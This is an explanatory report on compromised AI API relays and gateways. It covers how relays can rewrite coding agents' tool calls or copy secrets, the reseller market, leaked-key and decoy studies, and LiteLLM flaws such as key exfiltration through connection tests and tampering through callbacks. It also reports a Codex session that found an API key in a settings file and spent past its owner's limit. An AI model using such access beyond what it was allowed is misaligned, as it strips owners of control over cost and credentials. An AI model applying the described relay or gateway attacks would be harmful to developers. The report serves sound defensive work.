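# Compromised AI API relays: how they are taken over, how tampering is detected and how it can be prevented

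## What an AI API relay is and why its users must trust it

An AI API relay is a service that forwards a program's requests to the company that runs an AI model and passes back the answers. An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. A developer who builds on Claude, GPT or Gemini can send requests directly to the model's provider, using a key that the provider issued, or send them to a relay instead. Engineers and researchers also call such a service a router, a proxy or a gateway, and Chinese developers call it a transfer station (中转站).

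A user can add a relay by changing one setting, the address to which the software sends its requests, as Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Most software allows the change. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. Of the 25 agents or front ends where a custom address would make sense, 23 accept either a custom address or the user's own key.

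*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic study of hostile relays, points out that relays have access to every message in plaintext, and that no provider gives the client a cryptographic way to check that an answer arrived unchanged. Users must therefore trust the relay's operator to keep their traffic secret and not to alter it.

### One request, there and back

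Developers who use coding agents are most at risk from a compromised relay. A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run tests in a software project. The model cannot act on the developer's machine directly, so it returns a tool call, a structured instruction such as a shell command or a package installation, and the agent carries it out with the developer's own permissions.

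Suppose a developer asks such an agent to repair a failing build, and the agent's requests go through a relay. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe the path, which runs roughly like this:

1. The agent assembles a request. It holds the developer's instruction, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), definitions of the tools the model may call, and whatever files and command output the agent has gathered so far. The agent attaches a key that the relay issued.
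2. The agent opens a connection to the relay, encrypted with TLS (transport layer security, the encryption behind "https" addresses). This connection ends at the relay, which decrypts the request.
3. The relay checks the key, picks one provider account from a pool it manages and attaches that account's credential. It opens a separate TLS connection to the provider and sends the request on.
4. The model produces a response, perhaps a sentence of explanation and a tool call that installs a missing package. The provider encrypts this for the relay, the only party it is connected to.
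5. The relay decrypts the response, records how much text to bill for, and sends the response to the agent over the connection from step 2.
6. The agent runs the tool call and puts the output into its next request, which takes the same route.

Between the two connections, the relay holds the whole exchange in memory as unencrypted text, including the prompts, source files, tool definitions and results of earlier commands. The exchange also includes any password or access key in a file the agent opened, such as the cloud account credentials in a configuration file. Users may overlook these secrets and think only their API key is at risk. The relay also receives the model's tool calls before the agent does.

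Luo and colleagues represent a response as a pair, *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text the developer reads and *c* is the part the agent executes. Running *c* is safe to the extent that the model really produced it, which they write as auth(*c*) = 1. This condition holds on a direct connection because nobody else is on the path. It may fail when a relay is on the path, but the agent doesn't check and runs any *c* in the right format. A relay can therefore change the command and leave the explanation alone, so the developer reads a sensible explanation that doesn't match what the agent ran. Liu and colleagues divide the possible abuses into altering tool calls and copying secrets, and describe two variants of the first that are harder to detect.

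A developer might still notice a strange command before it runs, because coding agents can ask for confirmation of each tool call. But confirming every call is slow, and many developers turn this off. Their sessions are then auto-approved (some tools and papers call this "YOLO mode"), and tool calls from the relay run on the developer's machine without anyone checking them. Liu and colleagues observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passing through decoy relays they had set up, and 401 were auto-approved. Those sessions are not a random sample, since they had all ended up on badly secured relays, but Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) also write in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that most users run their coding agents this way.

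### Why encryption does not keep the relay out

Both connections in the example use sound encryption, but neither protects the developer from the relay. TLS guarantees that the agent is talking to the server at the address the developer entered, which is the relay, and that nobody between the agent and the relay can read or change the traffic. Stricter measures, such as certificate pinning (accepting only one known certificate for a server), make the agent more certain that it has reached the right relay, but they don't limit what the relay does with the content.

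The operator of an AI API relay can read and change traffic without breaking its encryption, because the user chose the relay and pointed the software at it. In an ordinary "man-in-the-middle" attack, an outsider has to defeat the encryption, forge a certificate or divert the route, which TLS is designed to make hard. Luo and colleagues call the relay problem one of trust rather than cryptography. The user agreed to let the relay read the traffic so that it can forward it, but never agreed to let it rewrite the commands, and nothing in the software separates the two permissions.

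A hostile relay differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that the model will read and obey them. A well-trained model may refuse those instructions, but its safety training can't stop a relay from changing its answer after it has finished. As Fu and colleagues note, the provider's model can behave exactly as intended while the developer's machine does something else.

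A relay has to read some of the traffic to route it, at least the name of the model. Encrypting everything from agent to provider is therefore not a workable remedy, because it would hide those fields too. Luo and colleagues conclude that any fix has to separate the routing information from the content, and current provider APIs offer no such separation.

### Who runs relays, and for whom

How much users must trust a relay depends on who operates it. Some organisations run their own, usually with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. According to Fu and colleagues, LiteLLM has roughly 40,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and its packaged version has been downloaded more than 240 million times, though the number of installations is well below that. A company puts the gateway between its staff and several providers. Staff then need only one key to use every model, the company keeps the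 real provider keys in one place, and the gateway can switch to another provider if one is down. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that companies also use such gateways to cache queries and cut their bills. Because the operator and the users belong to the same organisation, the main worry is an intruder.

Hosted aggregators sell a similar convenience to people who don't want to run a server. OpenRouter, the best known, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through one account, with a single bill. Its customers depend on an outside company, though a publicly identified one. Qian says such aggregators charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers.

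Most of the trouble described in the literature comes from resellers. A reseller collects accounts with the big providers, puts them behind a relay and sells access, usually far below the official price. Many use open-source templates such as new-api and sub2api, which have customer accounts and billing built in. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes new-api and its parent project one-api as neutral tools that plenty of companies run for their own staff. Lenhard objects to operators who stock a relay with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resell the access against the providers' terms. Customers see the same interface in either case.

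### The reseller market

Much of the demand comes from China. Anthropic does not serve mainland China, and it enforces this with phone checks, a requirement for an overseas credit card and, since April 2026, identity checks that ask selected users for an official document and a live selfie. Customers avoid these checks by buying through a reseller. They pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and the provider sees a request from the relay's address and account.

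Relays charge much less than the official price. In May 2026, Qian put the usual rate at about 1 yuan for each dollar's worth of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), and discounts at 70 to 90 per cent. The following month, 中国新闻周刊's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a report in the magazine China News Weekly, described advertisements at 7 per cent of the official price and competitors going down to 3 per cent. Vectoral, the company on whose site Lenhard published, lists median discounts of 94.1 to 97.8 per cent for the ten cheapest of the 49 relays it tracks. These are a vendor's own data about a problem it works on, and the ten cheapest relays are a poor guide to a typical one, but the figures agree with the magazine's.

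No one can resell access at 3 per cent of cost just by being efficient. Qian lists free trial credits farmed in bulk, one subscription split among many customers, and accounts bought with stolen cards as sources of cheap access. A relay operator interviewed by the Chinese magazine said that, as a rule of thumb, any price below a tenth of the official one depends on illicit supply. Some operators may also make money from the traffic by secretly answering with a cheaper model or by selling the logs. Several Chinese developers have said that the logs are the real source of profit, though Qian could not verify that operators sell them systematically. A low price does not prove tampering, but it does mean that customers are sending source code to someone whose income they cannot explain.

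Setting up a relay is also cheap. The operator who gave the rule of thumb about prices told the magazine that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan is enough, because the templates install with a single command. According to the article, a factory worker followed a tutorial to set up a new-api site and was soon taking in between 1,000 and more than 10,000 yuan a day. An operator like that may be honest but not know how to secure a server that holds other people's credentials.

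In September 2026, news reports about one study by the security firm Team Cymru gave both "more than 10,000" and "more than 80,000" as the number of relay servers. According to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000. The details that Team Cymru published about software cover only the eight-day count, in which 9,456 relays ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Both figures count servers rather than businesses, and neither shows how many relays tamper with traffic.

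Those two programs make up all but 58 of the 10,867. Lenhard, by contrast, found one-api or new-api behind almost every relay examined. The two observers probably looked at different parts of the trade. If so, even 80,000 may be well below the total.

Chinese authorities have begun to act against relays. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator announced that police had held him for 37 days. On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned developers about grey-market relays, as Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026). The trade has continued, however, and in October an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). A survey of 100 such services in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services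 Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), published in November by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, found that 40 per cent took cryptocurrency.

### Relays behind relays

A reseller often buys its access from another reseller. In an example from Liu and colleagues, recounted in Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a developer buys access from a seller on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The seller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the request to the host that runs the model. The request makes four hops, each over its own encrypted connection, and each recipient decrypts it.

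The developer in this relay chain has configured one address, the Taobao seller's, and cannot see the others. The seller knows its own supplier but may not know where the supplier sends the traffic. One dishonest relay anywhere in the chain is enough to compromise a response. If the aggregator in the middle changes a tool call, for example, the seller receives a well-formed response and forwards it without knowing about the change. OpenRouter and the model's host have no sign of the change either, because it happens after they have done their work correctly.

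### Three routes to the same position

How tampering comes about matters a great deal for preventing it, even though a tampered response looks the same to the agent in every case.

Some relays are malicious from the start, with operators offering cheap or free access to steal from users. Liu and colleagues caught 9 of 428 relays altering tool calls. Users can reduce this risk by choosing an operator carefully and testing the relay before relying on it.

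Other relays have honest operators but are taken over by someone else. An intruder may get in through an exposed management page or a flaw in the software, or may insert malicious code into the software's updates, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026. Microsoft (2026) has described compromises of AI systems that exposed both provider keys and the keys that proxies issue to their users. A relay's good reputation doesn't protect its users in this case, and the result of a test it passed last month may be out of date. The operator is also a victim, and is usually better placed than the customers to notice the takeover.

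An honest relay can also forward its traffic through a hostile one. A search of the honest relay's servers for an intruder will then find nothing, because its software is intact, its administrators are legitimate, and the responses were altered before they arrived. Its operator needs to know where the relay's own access comes from, but a reseller who bought a batch of cheap keys may not know.

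## Leaked keys and chains of relays

Cheap keys often belong to someone who never agreed to share them. A provider key is a string of characters, and the provider serves anyone who sends it. Keys from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't expire on their own, so a stolen copy works until the owner revokes the key by telling the provider to stop accepting it.

When a relay uses a stolen API key, it harms both the key's owner and the relay's customers. The owner pays for strangers' requests. The customers don't know whose account they are using, and their prompts, files and passwords may end up in that account's logs. Some sellers don't hand over the key but use it to forward customers' requests themselves, which lets them read everything too.

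### A key leaked on purpose

Liu and colleagues tested how honest-looking relays become compromised, in two experiments they call poisoning studies. In one, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators gather. They report that strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and that the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. At least one of those sessions contained several different credentials, according to Crosley.

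The researchers could not always determine who had used the key. A relay operator may have added it to a pool, someone without a relay may have used it directly, or a relay within a longer chain may have held it. The provider's logs don't distinguish these cases because the provider receives requests only from the last server in the chain, which may have any number of relays behind it.

Crosley concludes that whoever holds a reused key sees the traffic behind it in plaintext. This is true of the account's owner, who can consult its logs, and of every relay that forwards requests with the key. It is less clear for a stranger who has only copied the key. They can spend the owner's money, but what they can read depends on what the provider stores and lets key holders retrieve.

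### What customers on one key can learn about each other

Customers who share a provider key can also learn a little about each other's prompts through prompt caching, even if the relay is honest. When a long prompt arrives, the provider saves the work it did on the beginning, so a later request with the same beginning costs less. The response to that later request includes the number of input tokens that came from the cache.

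*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests for the leak with four requests. Alice sends a long random text through a relay, then Bob sends the same text from a separate account there. Alice repeats her text, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the reported counts of cached tokens are 0, *h*, *h*, 0, where *h* is above zero, Bob has read from a cache that Alice filled. Alice's repeat confirms that caching was working, and Bob's unrelated text rules out a provider that reports cached tokens for every request.

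Researchers connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none tied a customer to a particular provider credential. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's text on all five gateways. On OpenRouter, the researchers found the same leak between accounts for 12 of 28 model labels.

Bob must already have the text, so he learns only that some customer recently sent it. That could still confirm that a confidential system prompt is in use. In principle, he could also guess unknown text one token at a time. Sun and colleagues guessed eight tokens in a row this way on one commercial route, against a planted target with 65,536 possible values. Bob learns far less than a hostile relay can read, but he needs no special access.

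### Decoy relays that other relays adopted

In the other poisoning study, Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys. They ran vulnerable copies of Claude Relay Service on 20 domains, and copies of sub2api and a similar program, CLIProxyAPI, with weak passwords on 20 IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. The researchers interpret these as a mixture of routine scanning and attempts to reuse the relays, so the total is not a count of targeted attacks.

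Some visitors then began to send real work through the decoys. Crosley puts the volume at roughly 2 billion tokens, or about 13 GB of prompts and responses that the researchers could have read. The traffic contained 99 different credentials. It came from the 440 Codex sessions, which spanned 398 projects or machines and included 401 auto-approved sessions. An attacker in the researchers' position could have altered commands in every session, and even a crude change would have worked in the auto-approved ones.

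Someone other than the developers behind those sessions had added the decoys further along the relay chain, where the developers could not see them. The researchers could see how much traffic reached the decoys, but they could not reliably tell which relay further up the chain had connected to them, or whether its operator knew that the access was unauthorised.

The data belonged to strangers, so the researchers kept only aggregate figures and salted hashes. A salted hash is a code computed from a piece of text and a random value, which makes the original text hard for an outsider to recover by guessing. Hashes let the researchers count distinct credentials without storing them. The researchers also retired their own exposed credentials when the observation period ended.

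The two experiments show that this kind of reuse happens and that a single careless link can expose hundreds of projects. They can't show how likely a normal relay is to be drawn in, although *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the paper, treats them as a measure of that. Liu and colleagues leaked one key where relay operators would see it and deliberately left their decoys open, and they did not follow a sample of honest relays to see how many used either.

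### How keys get out

Developers leak many keys themselves. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper on credentials for AI agents, cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025 and an 81 per cent rise in leaks of AI-service secrets.

Mobile apps are another source of leaked keys. A developer who puts a provider key in an app exposes it to every user, because anyone can install the app and inspect its traffic. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 iPhone apps that had working AI features. They sent a prompt from each app, captured the request, and replayed it with harmless content. The server answered the replayed request for 282 apps, or 64 per cent.

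Only 54 of those apps gave away the provider's own key. In 28 of them, the request that exposed the key also contained the developer's system prompt. Another 92 apps sent requests to a server that the developer ran, which kept the provider key out of the app but answered anyone who found the address. Gao and colleagues describe such servers as open relays, and to a reseller they are as useful as a leaked key. The other 136 apps used a login token, usually meant to be temporary, that a stranger could copy and reuse.

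The researchers told the developers and tried the same requests again 90 days later. Of the 282 apps, 78 now refused the request, 83 had servers that no longer responded, and 66 still accepted it. The others returned errors or had hit a usage limit. The paper's abstract says that 72 per cent "remained exploitable", but that figure includes every app without a confirmed fix, and the tests showed this for only 23 per cent.

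Coding agents leak keys through skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, and these leaks matter more for relay users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills and found credential leaks in 520, about 3 per cent. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

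Debug logging accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities. A script prints a key, perhaps because its developer wanted to check that the key had loaded. Normally the key would appear only in a terminal window, but an agent framework collects the printed output and adds it to the model's context. The agent's next request to the provider then includes the key and passes through any relays on the way.

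Thieves also search for keys. A post on ai.rud.is (2026) describes a scanner that tried more than forty variations of a common settings file's address on three decoy servers. In six days it collected 52 sets of credentials, all of which the decoys were built to give away. Other thieves infect developers' computers with infostealers, programs that copy passwords and login sessions from the browser. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined stolen data from 5,871 infected machines, released on Telegram in August 2026, and found thousands of login sessions that were still valid.

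### Reselling stolen access

Security researchers call the theft of AI access "LLMjacking". A thief can use the access or sell it through a relay to customers who may not know it was stolen. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says many relay operators get the access they sell from stolen credentials.

The security company Pillar documented one such business between December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe three stages:

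1. Automated scanners search the internet for AI servers that accept requests without a password. These include privately run models, test systems and customer-service chatbots.
2. Other machines test each server that turns up, usually two to eight hours after it appears in public scan results. They try obvious placeholder keys, list the available models and check the quality of the answers.
3. A marketplace sells the access at 40 to 60 per cent below the usual price. It advertised itself as "The Unified LLM API Gateway", offered models from more than 30 providers, and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

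The gateway's customers sent their prompts through a criminal's relay and then, in at least some cases, through a stranger's server. The server's owner paid for the computing and might have had private conversations on the same machine.

Pillar attributes the operation to a person using the alias "Hecker", partly because that name appeared on the marketplace's administration page. The evidence linking the testing to the marketplace is fairly direct, since the tests came from the marketplace's own infrastructure. The size of the business is much less certain. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but Cohen and Fogel say in a longer version of the report that these came from several groups. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files and databases. Pillar did not measure how much of the marketplace's supply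 was stolen. It also sells protection against such attacks.

### Revoking a key, and doing it first

An owner who finds a key in a public place should revoke it straight away. Deleting the file that contains it does little, because copies may already exist. Chen and colleagues found that secrets which developers had removed from 107 original projects survived in more than 50 independent copies. Schmidt, Schrittwieser and Weippl analysed 10,331 phone apps and found that developers often remove a secret from a later version but forget to revoke it (University of Vienna, *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*).

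Revoking Liu and colleagues' leaked key would have ended its use at once, and revocation did work for 15 of the 54 iPhone apps that exposed a provider key. Gridinsoft's *AI Token Jacking* recommends disabling a leaked key, preserving the logs, and only then investigating how the key leaked. The investigation matters because the thief may control more than the key. Unit 42 describes attackers who take over a developer's account and create new keys there. The owner then has to secure the account and revoke any unrecognised keys, or the theft will continue.

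Of the 36 fully open iPhone apps that still worked after 90 days, 31 relied on servers that required no credentials, so there was no key to revoke. These servers need to check who is calling, which takes more work to set up than replacing a key. Cohen and Fogel point out that authentication would also have stopped the opportunistic part of Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Strong passwords would have protected relays like the weak-password decoys.

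### Short lifetimes and separate keys

A credential that expires quickly limits the damage from a leak even if nobody notices it, provided the server enforces the expiry date. In their follow-up, Gao and colleagues found that servers for 51 apps correctly rejected the old login tokens after 90 days, while those for 30 others still accepted them. Some of those 30 tokens had no expiry date, and one was valid for 100 years. In other cases the token had expired but the server never checked.

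Each user should also have a separate key for each purpose, with only the permissions that purpose needs. If a developer's test key leaks, the company can then revoke it without shutting down its main product, and can see from the usage record which key to investigate. Separate keys would not have prevented the abuse of Liu and colleagues' key, but in a real company they would have confined the abuse to one project and made it easier to trace.

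Separate keys may not stop the caching leak. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two keys in one organisation can share a cache. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a division within an organisation, and allows 100 workspaces. A relay with more customers than that must let some of them share a cache, unless it adds a label for each customer that the provider uses to keep their caches apart. Every later relay in the chain must preserve the label, because overwriting it reopens the leak. The researchers estimate that adding the label after the public part of the prompt raises costs by only 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

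### Spending limits and alerts

A spending limit caps how much a thief can cost the owner. Without one, the losses can be large. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which stolen keys could have cost an organisation more than $46,000 a day. A low limit would have cut off the leaked OpenAI key well before it reached 100 million tokens, and usage caps would have made the servers in Operation Bizarre Bazaar less profitable to resell.

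Some spending limits don't stop usage when they are reached. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, an OpenAI customer describes a Codex session that used up its subscription allowance, found an API key in a settings file and wrote scripts to continue with that key. The customer's bill for July was $812.47, although the organisation's limit was $600. This is one customer's account, and the customer's own agent did the spending, but a thief with the key could also have spent past the limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has asked providers for strict caps on each key, so that applications stop working the moment they reach the chosen amount. Until providers offer such caps, owners should test what happens at the limit before they rely on it.

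Alerts can catch abuse before it shows up on the bill, which Gridinsoft says may take hours or days. A sudden jump in token use, an unfamiliar model or a new location would each have been a reason to check the leaked key. Owners of exposed servers can watch for the placeholder keys that the marketplace's testers tried. Use of a canary credential is a clearer signal, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

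These measures protect the owner's money better than they protect a relay's customers. A limit that stops a key after an hour still leaves an hour of other people's prompts in the logs, and a few sessions can expose valuable credentials. The developers whose traffic reached the decoy relays could control what they sent, which included 99 credentials, but they could not have revoked the relays' keys or set their spending limits.

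The safest course is to keep credentials out of the agent's context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a key pasted into a chat gets copied into systems designed to store and retrieve text, so its owner can hardly tell how far it has spread. The paper proposes a vault, a separate program that holds the key and makes the authenticated call for the agent, so that the key never enters a prompt. Credentials that an agent must read should have narrow permissions and expire within hours. A developer who suspects a relay should replace every credential that has passed through it, including cloud and database passwords.

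## Takeover of a running gateway and how operators notice it

A company's gateway holds all of its provider keys, so whoever controls it can spend from every account and decide where each request goes.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes the takeover of a test gateway running LiteLLM and lists what an intruder would find, including the administrator's key, the database password and the key that decrypts stored credentials. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same machine, so anyone who controls the machine can decrypt them. Many gateways also connect models to a company's internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside programs. Those gateways hold credentials for the tools too, and they usually have permissions in the company's cloud account.

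### Default passwords and open consoles

Some owners never secure administrator access to their gateway. LiteLLM has one administrator credential, the master key, and its setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example. In February 2026 the cloud-security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, and 294 of them accepted the example key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Of those 294, 191 had no master key and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the key from the guide.

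Setting the master key also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM gave every visitor full administrator rights if the owner had not set the key. Owners can fix this without upgrading by setting a long random key. Waiting for a security notice before doing so is risky, because LiteLLM's developers do not count attacks that depend on setup mistakes as vulnerabilities.

It is unclear whether owners have become more careful since. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, but most seem to be decoys or test systems, so the two scans are not comparable.

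### Flaws in LiteLLM's own checks

A strong master key doesn't help if the code that checks keys is faulty. LiteLLM had such a flaw, listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-42208. It allowed SQL injection, in which software runs text supplied by a visitor as part of a database command. The injection happened while LiteLLM was checking the visitor's key, so an attacker did not need a valid one.

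The flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208* rates it critical because attackers without a login could read and change the gateway's database. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, are more cautious in *Security Update*, writing that the practical effect depends on who can reach the gateway, what the database stores and what permissions it grants. Attackers appear to have used the flaw, since OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

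Any LiteLLM account is enough to exploit CVE-2026-84377. A request to LiteLLM can carry settings as well as a prompt, and the gateway is supposed to reject settings that change where the call goes. Its check missed some of these settings, and missed others when a user placed them deeper inside the request. As OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes, a user could therefore send a call to their own server, and the gateway would attach the company's provider key to it. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 contain the fix, but versions from 1.89.0 onward and before 1.96.2 remained vulnerable.

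OSV gives this flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10, partly because the attacker has to log in first. This requirement offers little protection in a company where every developer has a gateway key, since an attacker needs to steal only one. On a relay that sells accounts to the public, any customer would already have the access needed.

OSV reports no attacks using CVE-2026-84377, but attackers have tried an older flaw of the same type. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,721 requests from 21 addresses that reached its decoy gateways between 7 April and 1 June 2026. In all but 17, the attackers misused a function that tests a model's settings, trying to make the gateway run the test against one of two outside servers and send its master key along. When the researchers replayed the request on a vulnerable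 copy of LiteLLM, the real key arrived at their own server and the gateway reported a successful test. The captured requests would have worked only on gateways that had no master key or used the example key from the guide.

LiteLLM's developers had fixed the original flaw, CVE-2024-6587, in version 1.44.8, but their fix checked only the top level of a request. The variant that Zenity Labs recorded put the same setting one level down. The researchers could still steal a key this way in version 1.82.0, but not in version 1.83.14. CVE-2026-84377 later covered further settings that the checks had missed. After three flaws of this kind, operators have good reason to restrict the gateway's destinations with a separate firewall instead of relying on LiteLLM to block every dangerous setting.

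### Flaws that let an intruder run programs

Other flaws give an intruder control of the whole server. One is CVE-2026-42271, which is also in LiteLLM's testing functions. An administrator can ask LiteLLM to test a connection to an MCP tool server, and for some of these servers the gateway has to start a program. LiteLLM ran whatever command the request named, without checking it. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on Wiz's decoys in which the command started a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026.

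An attacker can do this without logging in by combining it with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework Starlette. Researchers outside Wiz have linked the combination to Qilin, a ransomware group. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, describes similar intrusions in which attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, mined cryptocurrency and set up persistent access. An update closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who already has such access.

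Obsidian found a longer route that starts from an ordinary user's account and combines three flaws:

- LiteLLM lets a key carry a list of the functions it may use. The list should only narrow what a user can do, but the gateway also treated it as permission, so users could give themselves access to administrative functions (CVE-2026-47101).
- Users could edit their own account records, including the field that records whether they are an administrator (CVE-2026-47102).
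- Administrators can upload code that screens each request. LiteLLM was meant to confine this code but failed to, so it could run any program on the server (CVE-2026-40217).

Obsidian Security reported the flaws on 19 February 2026, and the developers released the last of the fixes on 25 April, in version 1.83.14.

The severity of such flaws depends partly on how hard it is to become an administrator. Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about how serious CVE-2026-59821, another flaw in the screening code, is. Wiz showed that it gave an attacker full control inside the gateway's container, the isolated environment in which it runs. LiteLLM's developers score it at 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account. Their reasoning holds for a well-run gateway, but anyone who had read the setup guide could have met that condition on the 294 gateways that accepted the example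 key.

### Takeover by reconfiguration

An intruder with administrative access can take control of a gateway's traffic without running any program on its server. The gateway stores a provider's address and a credential for each model it offers. The intruder replaces the provider's address with the address of their own server, which forwards each request to the real provider and returns the answer.

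After the takeover, users still receive answers from the model they asked for, and the provider still bills the usual account. TLS produces no warning, as with any hostile relay. The company's gateway is now the first relay in a chain the company doesn't know about, and the intruder receives the company's provider keys along with the traffic.

In this kind of takeover, the operator has to correct the address the gateway sends requests to before replacing the provider key. Otherwise, the gateway sends the new key to the intruder with the next request.

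There is little public evidence of this kind of lasting redirection. Of the 2,721 requests that Zenity Labs recorded, 2,704 each tried to divert a single test call and collect a key. Only one tried to save a new address in the gateway's settings, and that address pointed back to the gateway's own machine, so no outsider would have received any traffic. That attempt may have been a trial run. But a successful redirection would be much harder to notice than a cryptominer, so the small number of known attempts is not very reassuring.

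Instead of changing the address, an attacker can use LiteLLM's callbacks, pieces of code that run on every request and response and that companies normally use for jobs such as logging. After taking over its test gateway, Obsidian Security installed a callback that read prompts and changed responses on their way to a developer's copy of Claude Code. The gateway still sent its requests to the genuine provider, so checking the upstream addresses would not have revealed the tampering. Callbacks are listed in a configuration file and do not appear in LiteLLM's administration console.

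An attacker with administrative access to a gateway can also get into the company's cloud account. LiteLLM lets administrators create a route to any address, including the internal service that gives a cloud server its temporary credentials. Wiz used such a route to obtain those credentials in a test, even with the stricter version of Amazon's service turned on. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real company. LiteLLM's developers have not issued a fix because they assume that administrators are trustworthy.

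### AI agents that search for gateways

Attackers have begun to automate the search for vulnerable gateways. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers, captured requests from AI agents built with ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing computer systems by attacking them. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, writes that the requests included the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns.

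Amazon obtained these records because some decoys posed as services that run AI models. The attackers connected their agents to these decoys and used them for free access to models. With every request, an agent sent its instructions, the results of its earlier tool calls and its notes on what it had found. The attackers had sent everything to a server they did not control, as had the developers whose traffic reached the decoy relays in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

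According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), which summarises Amazon's full account of 13 November, the records covered hundreds of targets. The agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and pooled the ones that worked. The search then ran on models billed to those keys. The agents graded each find as a lead, a working key, or a measurable gain such as readable data or a balance to spend. They gave little value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days.

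Amazon names LiteLLM among the targets, along with one-api, new-api and sub2api, the programs behind much of the reseller market. The agents found most of their openings in careless setups, by looking for unfinished installations, management pages without a login, and default passwords. They also used a login bypass in one-api and related programs, for which nobody had named a fixed version by mid-November. Until a fix arrives, operators of those programs can only block outsiders from the login page.

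The records show what the agents tried and wrote down, though an agent's notes may overstate its success. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the records do not establish how many gateways lost keys, because the evidence comes from decoys and not from victims' own investigations.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes the same use of stolen model access, with intruders running attacking agents through other people's exposed AI servers without the owners' knowledge. The owner of a hijacked gateway may be paying for attacks on third parties, and the requests will appear to come from the owner's account.

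### Signs that an operator can look for

Operators cannot rely on the bill to reveal every kind of takeover, because different kinds show up in different records. If a thief copies a provider key and uses it elsewhere, the provider's usage record will contain calls that are missing from the gateway's log. If the thief uses the gateway itself, the calls will appear in both records, under a gateway key that nobody recognises or at a volume its owner cannot explain. A redirected gateway may show neither sign, because the intruder's server forwards each request once and the two records match.

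Outbound connections are more revealing. A gateway normally contacts a few providers, its database and perhaps some internal tools, so an unfamiliar destination stands out. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed a server named LiteLLM-Proxy repeatedly contacting cryptomining infrastructure after downloading a common mining program, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). The server connected applications to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* adds that the server's cloud permissions gave it access to Bedrock resources, so whoever installed the miner might have been able to use paid models as well.

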